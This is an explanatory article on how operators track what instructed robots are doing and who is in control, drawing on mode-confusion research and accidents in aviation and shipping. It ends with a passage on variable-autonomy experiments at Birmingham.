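# How operators know what an instructed robot is doing and committed to, and how mode confusion arises

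## What an operator needs to know about a robot that takes high-level instructions

A taskable robot is one that can carry out many different tasks on instruction, without a programmer rewriting its software for each one. Its operator is the person who instructs and supervises it, whether a trained professional or a householder. Operators can believe the robot is doing one thing while it is doing another. Researchers who study automated cockpits have recorded this mismatch among pilots since the 1980s and call it mode confusion. It has also occurred on ships and in cars. A robot that takes instructions in plain language adds a further difficulty, because one sentence sets off a long chain of actions that nobody chose individually.

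### Clearing the table

Suppose the owner of a home robot tells it to clear the table and take the dishes to the kitchen, then goes upstairs. This is a high-level instruction because it names a goal and leaves the steps to the robot. The table holds six plates, a glass half full of water, a vase and a newspaper. Before the robot moves anything, its software has to decide whether the vase counts as a dish, what to do with the water, and which load to take first. The robot then carries out subtasks, which are single steps such as "pick up the glass".

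When she comes down, the robot is standing still in the hallway with a plate in its hand. If it stopped because she has just walked into its path, she should step aside so that it can start again. If its planning software needs another ten seconds to choose the next step, she should wait. If the kitchen door is shut and the robot can't open it, she should open it. If an employee of the manufacturer has taken over the arm from another city, she should keep her hands off the plate. All of these look the same from the stairs, and to tell them apart she needs answers to four questions.

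1. What is the robot doing now?
2. What is it committed to doing next?
3. What would make it drop or change that?
4. Who is in control?

In 1989 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener reported that airline pilots were asking similar questions about their flight computers: what is it doing now, what will it do next, and why did it do that?

A commitment is a goal or plan that the robot will keep pursuing until a stated condition ends it, and that the operator relies on. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined this notion precisely. A forecast that the robot will probably take the glass next is not a commitment if the robot would take a plate that happened to be nearer. The ending condition is part of the commitment. An order may state it or, like the order to the table-clearing robot, leave it out, and some robots store it in a form that people can read. *Communicating, Interpreting,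 and Executing High-Level Instructions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Trivedi, Langley and colleagues, 2011) describes an indoor search robot that could accept an order to go down a hallway until it found an open door. Its software turned the "until" into a data structure that specifies the open door as the result that completes the hallway walk.

Control authority belongs to whoever determines the robot's actions at a given moment, whether that is the operator, the robot or a remote person. For example, owners of NEO, a home robot from 1X, can schedule remote experts to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

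The owner in the hallway lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used model divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant facts, here that the gripper has closed on a half-full glass. Comprehension is understanding what those facts mean for the task, here that the robot is about to carry an open glass of water across a carpet. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next, probably a wet carpet. Knowing what would make the robot change course requires a harder kind of projection, about situations that may never arise, and the owner cannot learn this just by watching the robot, however long they watch.

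### Modes and mode errors

The owner exercises supervisory control over her robot. She sets goals, monitors and steps in when necessary, while a computer controls the robot from moment to moment. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, point out that because such systems are flexible, the supervisor must know more about the system than before, and must also keep track of which mode it is in and what it is doing in that mode.

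"Mode" has two well-known definitions in interface design. Larry Tesler, who worked on early word processors at Xerox's PARC laboratory, defined it as a lasting state of the interface that isn't tied to any particular object and whose only role is to "place an interpretation on operator input". Caps lock is an example. Jef Raskin's definition in *The Humane Interface* also takes the user's attention into account. He calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture when the system's response to that gesture depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state.

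The two definitions give different results for the plate in the hallway. Suppose the robot has a carrying state, in which its fingers tighten when the plate slips, and a handover state, in which they open when someone pulls. By Tesler's definition, these are two modes however clearly the robot displays them. By Raskin's, a light on the wrist that shows the current state removes the mode for an owner who is looking at the wrist, but a status page on a tablet in the kitchen doesn't remove it for an owner in the hallway.

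Both definitions concern input, but a robot in the wrong state can spill water without any input. For robots, a mode is therefore a state of the machine that determines how it behaves and how it interprets the next input. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode or behaviour the operator believes is active and the one that is actually active. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator assumes but is wrong in the actual one, such as pulling on the plate while the robot is in its carrying state. Confusion can last for minutes before any error. An owner who wrongly believes that the robot is waiting to hand her the plate is already confused, but she makes a mode error only when she pulls. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats mode error as a joint breakdown of human and machine, since it requires both a user who loses track of the configuration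 and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations.

### The layers of an instructed robot

Many current robots divide the work among several programs arranged in layers. One example is Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes one model that interprets the user's request, reasons about the steps and tracks progress, and another that converts each step into movement.

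The upper model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is the planner. It is a language model that also takes in images, video and sound. According to its technical summary, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it outputs only text, so it cannot move an arm by itself. Developers declare the lower-level controls as tools, which the planner calls (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). In the dining room, such a call might be "pick up the glass".

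The planner is surrounded by more conventional software, which engineers call a harness. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), the harness maintains the plan, stores what earlier observations showed, and checks whether each step worked. It also holds the task queue, the list of subtasks finished, under way and waiting. One practical reason to keep these records outside the model is that the model can take in only a limited amount of input at a time. ER 2's limit is 128,000 tokens (the units into which a model divides its input), and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* estimates that a window of that size holds roughly three minutes of dense video and sensor data. Parada speaks of tasks lasting several minutes, so without the harness's records, the planner could lose its view of the first plate before the last one reaches the kitchen.

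A vision-language-action model (VLA) sits below the queue. It is a learned policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Some robots instead use a library of separate skills, such as one routine for grasping and another for walking. A VLA produces movement in short chunks. *CLIFT* (2026) describes one on a Unitree G1 humanoid that outputs 1.6 seconds of movement, waits until the robot has executed it, and then computes the next chunk. A faster controller below the VLA converts its output into joint commands and keeps the robot upright. A VLA could in principle take the whole instruction, but designers put a planner above it because, as *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) notes, single VLAs remain limited on long tasks and on tasks that need abstract reasoning.

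The safety layer is partly outside this stack. In the design Grid Robotics proposes, the lower layers enforce hard limits on force and speed, and a separate monitor checks for collisions, faults, people entering the workspace and sudden user commands. The monitor can trigger a protective stop without waiting for the planner.

### Where the four answers are

| Layer | What it holds while the robot clears the table | Answers it can supply |
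|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | The owner's sentence, an interpretation of it, the latest choice of subtask | Why the robot is doing this subtask; part of what would change the plan |
| Task queue and records | Subtasks finished, under way and waiting | What comes next; the name of the current subtask |
| VLA or skill library | The next second or two of movement | The present movement, without its purpose |
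| Safety layer | Limits and rules for stopping | What would stop the robot at once |

The table has no row for who is in control, because none of these layers needs that information. Hansen and Xu report tests of ER 2 with three kinds of executor beneath it: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a human controlling the robot remotely. A planner can issue the same call in each case, so its log may not show whether software or a person moved the arm. A designer who wants the owner to know who is in control has to record it separately, wherever the system decides whose commands reach the motors.

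Even the name of the current subtask is weaker evidence than it seems. A grasping skill can report success while the cup is still on the shelf. The robot can also drop a cup after grasping it, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* asks the harness to keep "the cup was grasped" distinct from "the cup is still held". Planners can check progress from video, with mixed results. In the developer's own tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of task completion and chose the right band 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a miss may be only one band off, but an owner who hears that the table is "nearly clear" should not rely too heavily on that report.

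Information about what would make the robot change course is more scattered than the other answers an operator needs. Some of it is in fixed rules in the safety layer, and some is in the time limits and preconditions of individual skills. The rest is computed only when it is needed, such as a language model's response to a plate that breaks on the way to the kitchen. Stopping can also change the robot's mode. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Both the halt and the restart are indirect mode changes, which the machine or the situation causes without a direct command from the operator. An owner who steps back from the motionless robot may restart it unintentionally.

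It is hard for one layer to hold all the information about what a robot is doing, partly because the layers work at different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives several seconds to tens of seconds for one decision by a large general-purpose planner, against 5 to 200 updates a second for the skills that control movement and 50 to 1,000 for the control of the body. A VLA that acts in chunks of 1.6 seconds would finish six of them during a ten-second decision, so the planner's information about the present is always somewhat out of date. A protective stop also has to work when the planner has failed, so it can't depend on the planner's records. And delegation saves effort only if the layers exchange little, so the VLA gets the same instruction, "pick up the glass", whether the glass is going to the dishwasher or the bin.

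Some robots lack even a readable queue. In Figure's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1, the upper model passes the lower one a string of numbers rather than words, so nobody can read the high-level decision from it. The model π0.5 instead first proposes a subtask in words and then produces movement to fit it, as *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes. An interface for a robot like this can show the owner the proposed subtask. For Helix or GR00T N1, engineers would have to infer the subtask or train another model to supply it.

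### The price of a short command

With a joystick, the owner would have had to steer the gripper to every object, which is tedious, but she would have known what the robot was doing because she was controlling it. When she gives a one-sentence instruction instead, she no longer has to steer, but she also loses that knowledge. Something else now decides whether each of the nine objects on the table goes, where it goes and when. That makes 27 choices before the robot grasps anything. Parada says the longer tasks of Gemini Robotics 2 involve "hundreds of decisions". A five-minute job contains nearly 190 chunks of 1.6 seconds, and a controller running at 50 updates a second makes 15,000 adjustments in that time. The owner set none of this state directly, and any part of it may matter.

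This would trouble her less if the robot always finished the job. Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of trials of whole household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them, according to Market Business News. At that rate, she would often find a task unfinished, with a plate left in the hallway, for example.

Older evidence also suggests that operators work better with a robot when they understand its behaviour. In *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools* (2007), Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues warned that autonomy may make an operator's task more complex. They described an experiment at the Idaho National Laboratory in which people worked with a mobile robot that could take the initiative. Participants who understood and trusted its behaviour did much better than they had under remote control. Those who said that the robot's initiative confused them did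 worse than under remote control, and some operators fought the robot for control. The experimenters did not control who understood the robot, so poor performance may have caused some of the confusion. Still, the same autonomy helped one group and hurt the other, which is hard to explain by the quality of the robot alone.

The owner doesn't necessarily need to see everything. Bruemmer and colleagues cite behavioural research in which passing a system's complexity on to its users raised stress and failure rates. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, call for robots to convey their internal state and upcoming actions, but do not require that people can interpret every stage of the software. Sometimes people need very little information. Bruemmer and colleagues describe a robot that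 wandered around a computer graphics conference taking photographs. Visitors who heard about its navigation and face-detection algorithms still had no idea what it was trying to do, and some stomped off when it rolled away from them. Visitors who heard "It's an event photographer" knew how to behave, but they also credited it with social skills it lacked and took offence when it ignored their waving. Because the camera did not move when it took a picture, many assumed that it wasn't taking any. The designers added a flash that fired slightly after each photograph, too late to light anything, and the complaints ended.

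## How mode confusion arises in cockpits and on ships

Researchers developed the idea of mode error for word processors and similar devices, where a mode such as caps lock changes only when somebody presses a key. The idea did not fit well with the autopilots that airlines were using by the late 1980s, which could change mode several times in one descent without any pilot touching the controls. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, revised the idea for supervised automation, drawing on a survey of airline pilots, observations of training sessions and a simulator experiment.

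They studied the flight management system, the set of computers that can guide an airliner from takeoff to landing. Pilots enter a whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard unit. They use a separate control panel to dial in single targets, such as a heading, and press buttons to choose modes. The main flight display shows the active modes as abbreviations called flight mode annunciations.

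### Why an autopilot is harder to follow than a word processor

When someone types with caps lock on, the error is an action, the capitals appear at once so the typist can delete them, and the mode changes only when the typist presses a key. Sarter and Woods argued that in a cockpit, a mode error can also be a failure to act, its effects can be delayed, and the mode can change without the pilot's input.

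Mode confusion arises partly because there are so many modes. One cockpit system that researchers studied offered at least five ways to change altitude. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that by 2004 Boeing researchers put the total for a typical airliner at about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Several are active at once. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) describes the status of a complex system as a vector, a list with one active mode for each subsystem. If those 25 modes were split into 5 for thrust, 10 for lateral and 10 for vertical control, there could be up to 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 combinations, though the system would rule many of them out. A pilot has to read each active mode separately and work out what the combination will do.

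Modes also change for more reasons than before. The pilot can press a button, the situation can trigger a change, as when the aircraft levels off at its target altitude, or the system can change mode to protect the aircraft. The second and third kinds are indirect mode changes, and a pilot who tracks only their own inputs will miss them. For example, if a pilot in vertical speed mode asks for a climb that is too steep, the aircraft slows. When its speed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to a mode called level change, which restores the speed and may alter the rate of climb dramatically.

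Even a direct command's effect can depend on something the pilot isn't thinking about. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot disregards programmed altitude limits. A pilot could enter this mode by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, by pulling the speed knob while another mode called expedite was active, or by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of the old target. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot entered it the third way, without realising how close the aircraft was to the old target. He didn't expect a mode change, so he had little reason to check for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

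When automation runs unattended for long periods, a wrong setting may have no visible effect until much later, and the pilot's mistake may be a failure to step in. Two pilots also share the system, so one may not know what the other has changed. Sarter and Woods therefore shifted attention from mode error to mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

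### What pilots knew about their own autopilot

Sarter and Woods sent their questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Experience helped, since 67% of those with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed. These percentages may not hold for the pilots who did not reply, who perhaps had fewer surprises to report.

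In 38 incident reports, pilots had trouble with the logic of vertical navigation, the mode that calculates and flies a whole climb or descent. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. The 54 reports of rejected data entries arose largely because the airline was using three versions of the software at once, rather than because of mode confusion.

In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not update the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent should start, the aircraft stayed level, although the autopilot, automatic throttle and vertical navigation were all engaged. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per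 minute to get back to its calculated path.

To find out how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots through a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked the pilot what the system would do next. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern.

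The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward to takeoff thrust, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the automatic throttle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

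Later the experimenters asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode during the final descent, as a pilot might have to do to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways, seven knew none, and seven others named a method that worked and at least one that did not. The experimenters also simulated the loss of the radio signal that marks the descent path. The only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and a few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

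The pilots had mostly not known about these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods' explanation is that pilots learn a small set of methods that work on ordinary flights and rarely face situations that would expose a misunderstanding.

The pilots in the experiment only described an abandoned takeoff, and some might have done the right thing from habit in a real one. The sample was also small, with twenty volunteers from one airline. But the same kinds of difficulty appeared in the survey, the experiment and Sarter's observations of ten crews in training.

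### Air Inter 148

Degani and colleagues attribute mode problems to three sources: operators misidentify the current mode, do not understand how the system behaves in it, or cannot predict what the next mode change will do. The Bangalore crash looks like a failure of prediction. Air Inter flight 148 is the standard example of misidentification, although nobody has proved that its crew misidentified the mode.

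On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The captain, who was flying, had 8,806 hours of experience but only 162 on the A320, according to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew had prepared to approach one runway but had to switch to another at short notice, so the captain went through the new approach while already manoeuvring for it. The new approach required a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees.

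On the A320, a pilot could command a descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, using the same knob and small window for both and a button to switch between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". Letters near the number showed the active mode, which also appeared on the main flight display. In one crash, the crew's recorded conversation indicates that they intended a 3.3-degree descent, or about 800 feet per minute. The autopilot was instead descending at 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground about 45 seconds after the descent began.

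The commission of investigation judged it "quite probable" that the pilots had misunderstood the vertical mode or set the value incorrectly, and "very improbable" that the control unit was faulty. Both pilots died, so nobody could ask them what they had believed. Later accounts sometimes omit this uncertainty. For example, an FAA-funded website that Rosenkrans cites gives the wrong belief about the mode as the reason for the descent. Adenot and Nehme, in *A320 Strasbourg 1992 Accident Analysis*, list another possibility, that the captain meant to use vertical speed mode but automatically dialled 3.3 because that was the number in his briefing. In that case he knew the mode but entered the wrong value, and a clearer mode label might not have helped him.

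Other failures allowed the wrong descent to continue until the fatal crash. The pilots, who had never flown together, barely communicated and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning, which French rules did not yet require. Almost seven weeks earlier, the same captain was flying another A320 when its descent steepened, without explanation, to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled off, so he could evidently correct such a descent when he noticed it. After the accident, the display was changed to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

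### Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was. Nobody was killed or injured, but the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

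The officers believed that the autopilot was steering by satellite position, but this was true only for the first 52 minutes. Then the GPS receiver's antenna cable came apart, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from a starting point, the speed log and the gyrocompass, without allowing for wind, current or waves. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect this change of mode. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate while the wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

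The receiver did show what had happened. According to Revista Marítima Brasileira (2001), a Brazilian maritime journal, its screen still displayed latitude and longitude, along with the letters "DR". Nobody noticed for about 34 hours. The autopilot's off-track alarm, set to 200 metres, gave no protection because the estimated position stayed on the planned route while the ship drifted away from it. The bridge also had a receiver for Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, which the crew used to find their position after the grounding. A lookout had reported "blue and white water dead ahead" before the grounding. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing.

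The evidence for mode confusion is much stronger here than at Strasbourg. The receiver's mode change is well established, and the officers' actions make sense only if they trusted the position it gave. The change was indirect, caused by a broken cable, and the officers' error was to leave the position unchecked. The original idea of mode error would not cover this case, because the officers pressed no wrong button.

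### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The mode changes before the crash happened in several steps.

1. Five nautical miles from the runway the aircraft was well above the normal approach path, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected a mode called flight level change.
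2. In this mode the aircraft heads for whatever altitude the crew has selected. The crew had set 3,000 feet, in case they had to break off the landing, and the aircraft was below that. It began to climb.
3. To stop the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD.
4. In HOLD, the automatic throttle does not control airspeed. The pilot pitched the nose down to descend, and the engines stayed at idle.

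After the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco, the airline maintained that the crew had reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land, according to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014). The mode display had changed to HOLD, but neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer sitting behind them noted the change, according to the aviation safety reference SKYbrary (*B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*).

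Reading the annunciation might not have been enough, because "hold" has two meanings. In "altitude hold", the autopilot maintains the altitude, but HOLD on its own leaves the thrust levers where they are and lets the speed change. The NTSB's probable cause begins with the crew's mismanagement of the descent and includes their unintended deactivation of airspeed control. The contributing factors, as the Flight Safety Foundation quotes them, include complexities of the automation that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, which "increased the likelihood of mode error". The crew did not understand how the system behaved, which is the second of Degani's sources.

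The crew also departed slightly from procedure and so lost a chance to recover. For visual approaches, Asiana required crews to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same moment before turning one back on. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, this would have reset the automatic throttle and allowed it to control speed again. A pilot could easily think the rule only concerned the display. Asiana argued that the automatic throttle should have kept maintaining speed after entering HOLD. That design would have made this particular misunderstanding harmless.

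### Whether pilots look at the mode display

In all three accidents, a display in front of the crew showed the actual mode. Investigators could establish this from recordings and equipment, but not where anyone had been looking.

In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements, recorded their actions and tested their understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode annunciations. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation without working out what it meant for the flight. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the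 study for this last point and adds that an operator can be aware of information without looking at it. Eye tracking can therefore show whether a pilot looked at a display, but not whether the pilot understood it.

Drawing pilots' attention to a mode change does not always help enough. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing's displays briefly show a green box around a new mode, yet company research found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of these changes. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays showed each change normally, but 11 of 12 pilots still deviated significantly from the intended flight path.

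A careful pilot can still miss a mode change, because the crew expects most changes and a pilot who stared at the annunciations would neglect the speed. Problems arise when a change has an unexpected cause. In a 2007 incident, the captain of a Boeing 737-700 was turning to an assigned heading when the aircraft flew through another aircraft's wake. The turbulence knocked the autopilot out of heading mode, and neither pilot noticed until air traffic control called, when they were about 70 degrees off course. The same year, a first officer on a DC-9 accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing while wiping its panel with a wet cloth.

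Barshi, a NASA researcher and licensed airline pilot, writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) that crews still struggle to move from supervising automation to taking over in time. He wants systems to show impending mode changes, and also to show when the conditions for an expected change have not been met. On Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course, the autopilot probably stayed in heading mode when the crew expected it to switch to navigation mode. An annunciator that highlights only mode changes would not have alerted them to this.

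### Does "mode awareness" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that much of the vocabulary of human factors only renames what happened. They called such concepts folk models. Their main example was complacency, but they extended the criticism to situation awareness, the broader concept that includes mode awareness. Their objection would therefore apply to saying that a crew crashed because they lost mode awareness. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no observation can refute them, and that people apply them far beyond the situations in which they first made sense.

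Air Inter 148 shows how loss of mode awareness can become a circular explanation. The evidence that the pilots had lost track of the vertical mode is largely that the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and they did not stop it. If an investigator then cites the loss of awareness as the cause of the descent, the explanation rests on the event it is meant to explain. It also relies on hindsight, because the investigator judges the crew's knowledge by what they now know was important. At the time, the crew had a runway change, the wind and the lateral track to deal with.

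Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, a pilot whose autopilot is working well may perform perfectly with little idea of what it is doing, and this lack of awareness shows only when something fails. They also argued that the concepts help to diagnose problems, because poor awareness and excessive workload need different remedies.

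The reply works when someone has measured awareness before the outcome. Sarter and Woods did this by asking pilots which annunciations would appear during the takeoff run. Pilots often predicted wrongly even when the simulated takeoff went well, so claims about their knowledge could be tested separately from the outcome. The reply is weaker for accident reports, because investigators usually have to infer the crew's beliefs from the crash. Interviews with surviving pilots can help, but what pilots have learned since the crash can distort their memories of what they believed.

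Sarter and Woods had anticipated part of the criticism. They wrote that situation awareness was "just a label" for a variety of mental activities, such as directing attention and simulating what will happen next, and that researchers should study those activities instead of refining the definition. They also warned about a popular way of measuring it, which is to freeze the simulator and question the pilot. A pilot who is asked about the altitude target learns that it matters. Their own experiment partly shared this problem, because it included questions to pilots during quiet periods of the flight.

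The term is therefore safest when used narrowly, for a specific mismatch between what the crew believed the automation would do and what its mode made it do. For example, evidence can support or undermine the claim that the crew believed the automatic throttle would maintain speed when it was in a mode that does not, and that claim also identifies something a designer can change. The statement that the crew "lost mode awareness" is too vague to test or to show a designer what to change.

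### Which causes carry over to instructed robots

Indirect mode changes also occur with instructed robots, probably more often than in cockpits or on ships. If a robot halts when people are nearby, a visitor who has given it no instructions may trigger the change.

The failure on the Royal Majesty could recur almost unchanged in a mobile robot. The ship's receiver detected the loss of its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, but the autopilot steered by the resulting estimate as if nothing had changed. A robot that can no longer detect its landmarks can also use dead reckoning, estimating its position from the turning of its wheels, but the estimate goes wrong when the wheels slip. A map on the owner's tablet would still show a precise dot in the kitchen. The robot needs to warn both the owner and any program that uses the position.

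Mode confusion can also arise when operators expect a machine to infer their intent as a person would. Several pilots in the simulator entered a new target, forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compared the aircraft with a human colleague, who would understand that a new target is meant to be reached. Talking to a robot may strengthen this expectation, because speech makes the comparison with a person more natural than a keyboard does. An owner who tells a robot in mid-task that the good glasses go on the top shelf will expect it to act on that now, but the software may store the remark for the next job or apply it only to glasses the robot hasn't yet picked up.

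The finite list of modes carries over less well to instructed robots. An airliner's 25 or so modes have names and fixed rules, even if the manual explains some of them badly. A vision-language-action model may handle a wet glass differently from a dry one without entering any state that an engineer has named. The owner then has no mode label to misread, but the manufacturer can't print a complete list of the robot's behaviors, and the next change in behavior is harder to predict. The planner above such a model and the safety layer around it can still have named modes, and the lessons from the cockpit apply directly to those.

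The pilots who missed mode changes were professionals who had studied the system, sat facing its displays and had a colleague checking their work. A householder gets a short introduction at most and may be in another room while the robot works. More training, the usual remedy in aviation, is therefore a weak remedy at home, and a display that the user must check regularly is even weaker.

One advantage the household operator has over a flight crew is time to work out what is wrong. An aircraft has to keep flying in the meantime, and the crew at Strasbourg had 45 seconds. A wheeled robot carrying plates can usually stand still for as long as its owner needs. This advantage shrinks when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a two-legged robot halfway down a flight of stairs or one holding a pan of hot oil over a stove.

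## Confusion about who is in control

The crew of Asiana 214 believed that the automatic throttle was controlling their speed, but it was in HOLD mode, and neither the throttle nor the crew was controlling the speed. This kind of mode confusion, about who is in control, has more chances to arise when control changes hands often. In one evening, control of a home robot may pass from its software to the owner, back to the software, and then to an employee of the manufacturer.

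### Variable autonomy

A system has variable autonomy if a person and a robot can trade control during a task by switching between levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, teleoperation, the person steers the robot directly. At the highest, the robot navigates to a goal on its own. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) classifies such systems by who can start a switch. In a human-initiative system only the operator can, and in a robot-initiative system only the software can. In a mixed-initiative system both can, and each can override the other. Whenever the software can start a switch, an indirect mode change can alter the operator's own authority.

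Designers also have to decide how the robot announces a change of control and what happens to the task in progress. Suppose the owner takes hold of the robot's arm, guides a plate around a sleeping dog and lets go. The robot could wait for instructions, plan a new route, or return to its old route, which leads over the dog. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated car that returns to its old route in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Its automation gives up all authority when the driver applies a torque above 0.2 newton metres to the wheel. Once the torque has stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually takes authority back and steers towards its pre-recorded path. A driver who swerves around a motorcycle and then relaxes therefore returns control to software that still takes no account of the motorcycle.

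### The Birmingham experiments

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (2016), Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had 24 people drive a simulated wheeled robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres and back. The operators saw only the robot's camera picture and a map. They could steer with a joystick, or click a place on the map and let the robot drive there.

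The experimenters hindered the robot and the operator in different parts of the maze. In one area they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which degraded its navigation. In another they showed the operator ten cards, each showing two objects, and asked whether the objects were identical. Each operator tried joystick control, autonomy, and a human-initiative system with a button for switching between the two. In various circumstances, operators did better with the button than with joystick control or autonomy alone.

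The 2019 paper added software that could start a switch itself. It ran a planner on an idealised map, without noise or unexpected obstacles, to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The raw error was the difference between this expert speed and the robot's actual speed:

e_t = s_E − s_R

The software smoothed this error over time so that it would ignore brief hesitations:

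E_t = 0.06 e_t + 0.94 E_(t−1)

In the first version, control switched whenever the smoothed error, E, exceeded 0.07 metres per second. The largest raw error the system allowed for was 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that had been making perfect progress got stuck, E would cross the threshold at the twentieth update. In a pilot test, this version switched so often that it hindered the operators. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, which grades an error as small, medium or large. They also stopped the software from switching control while the robot was reversing, because they assumed that whoever was in control was already getting it out of trouble.

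When the software switched levels, the operator heard an alarm and a synthetic voice naming the new level, and saw a message on the screen. The alarm was the one used for engine failure in aircraft. The table shows average results. Workload was measured with a standard questionnaire, on which higher scores mean a harder task.

| Setting | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload | Switches per run |
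|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people | Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot, 16 people | Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated robot, 16 people | Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Either | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

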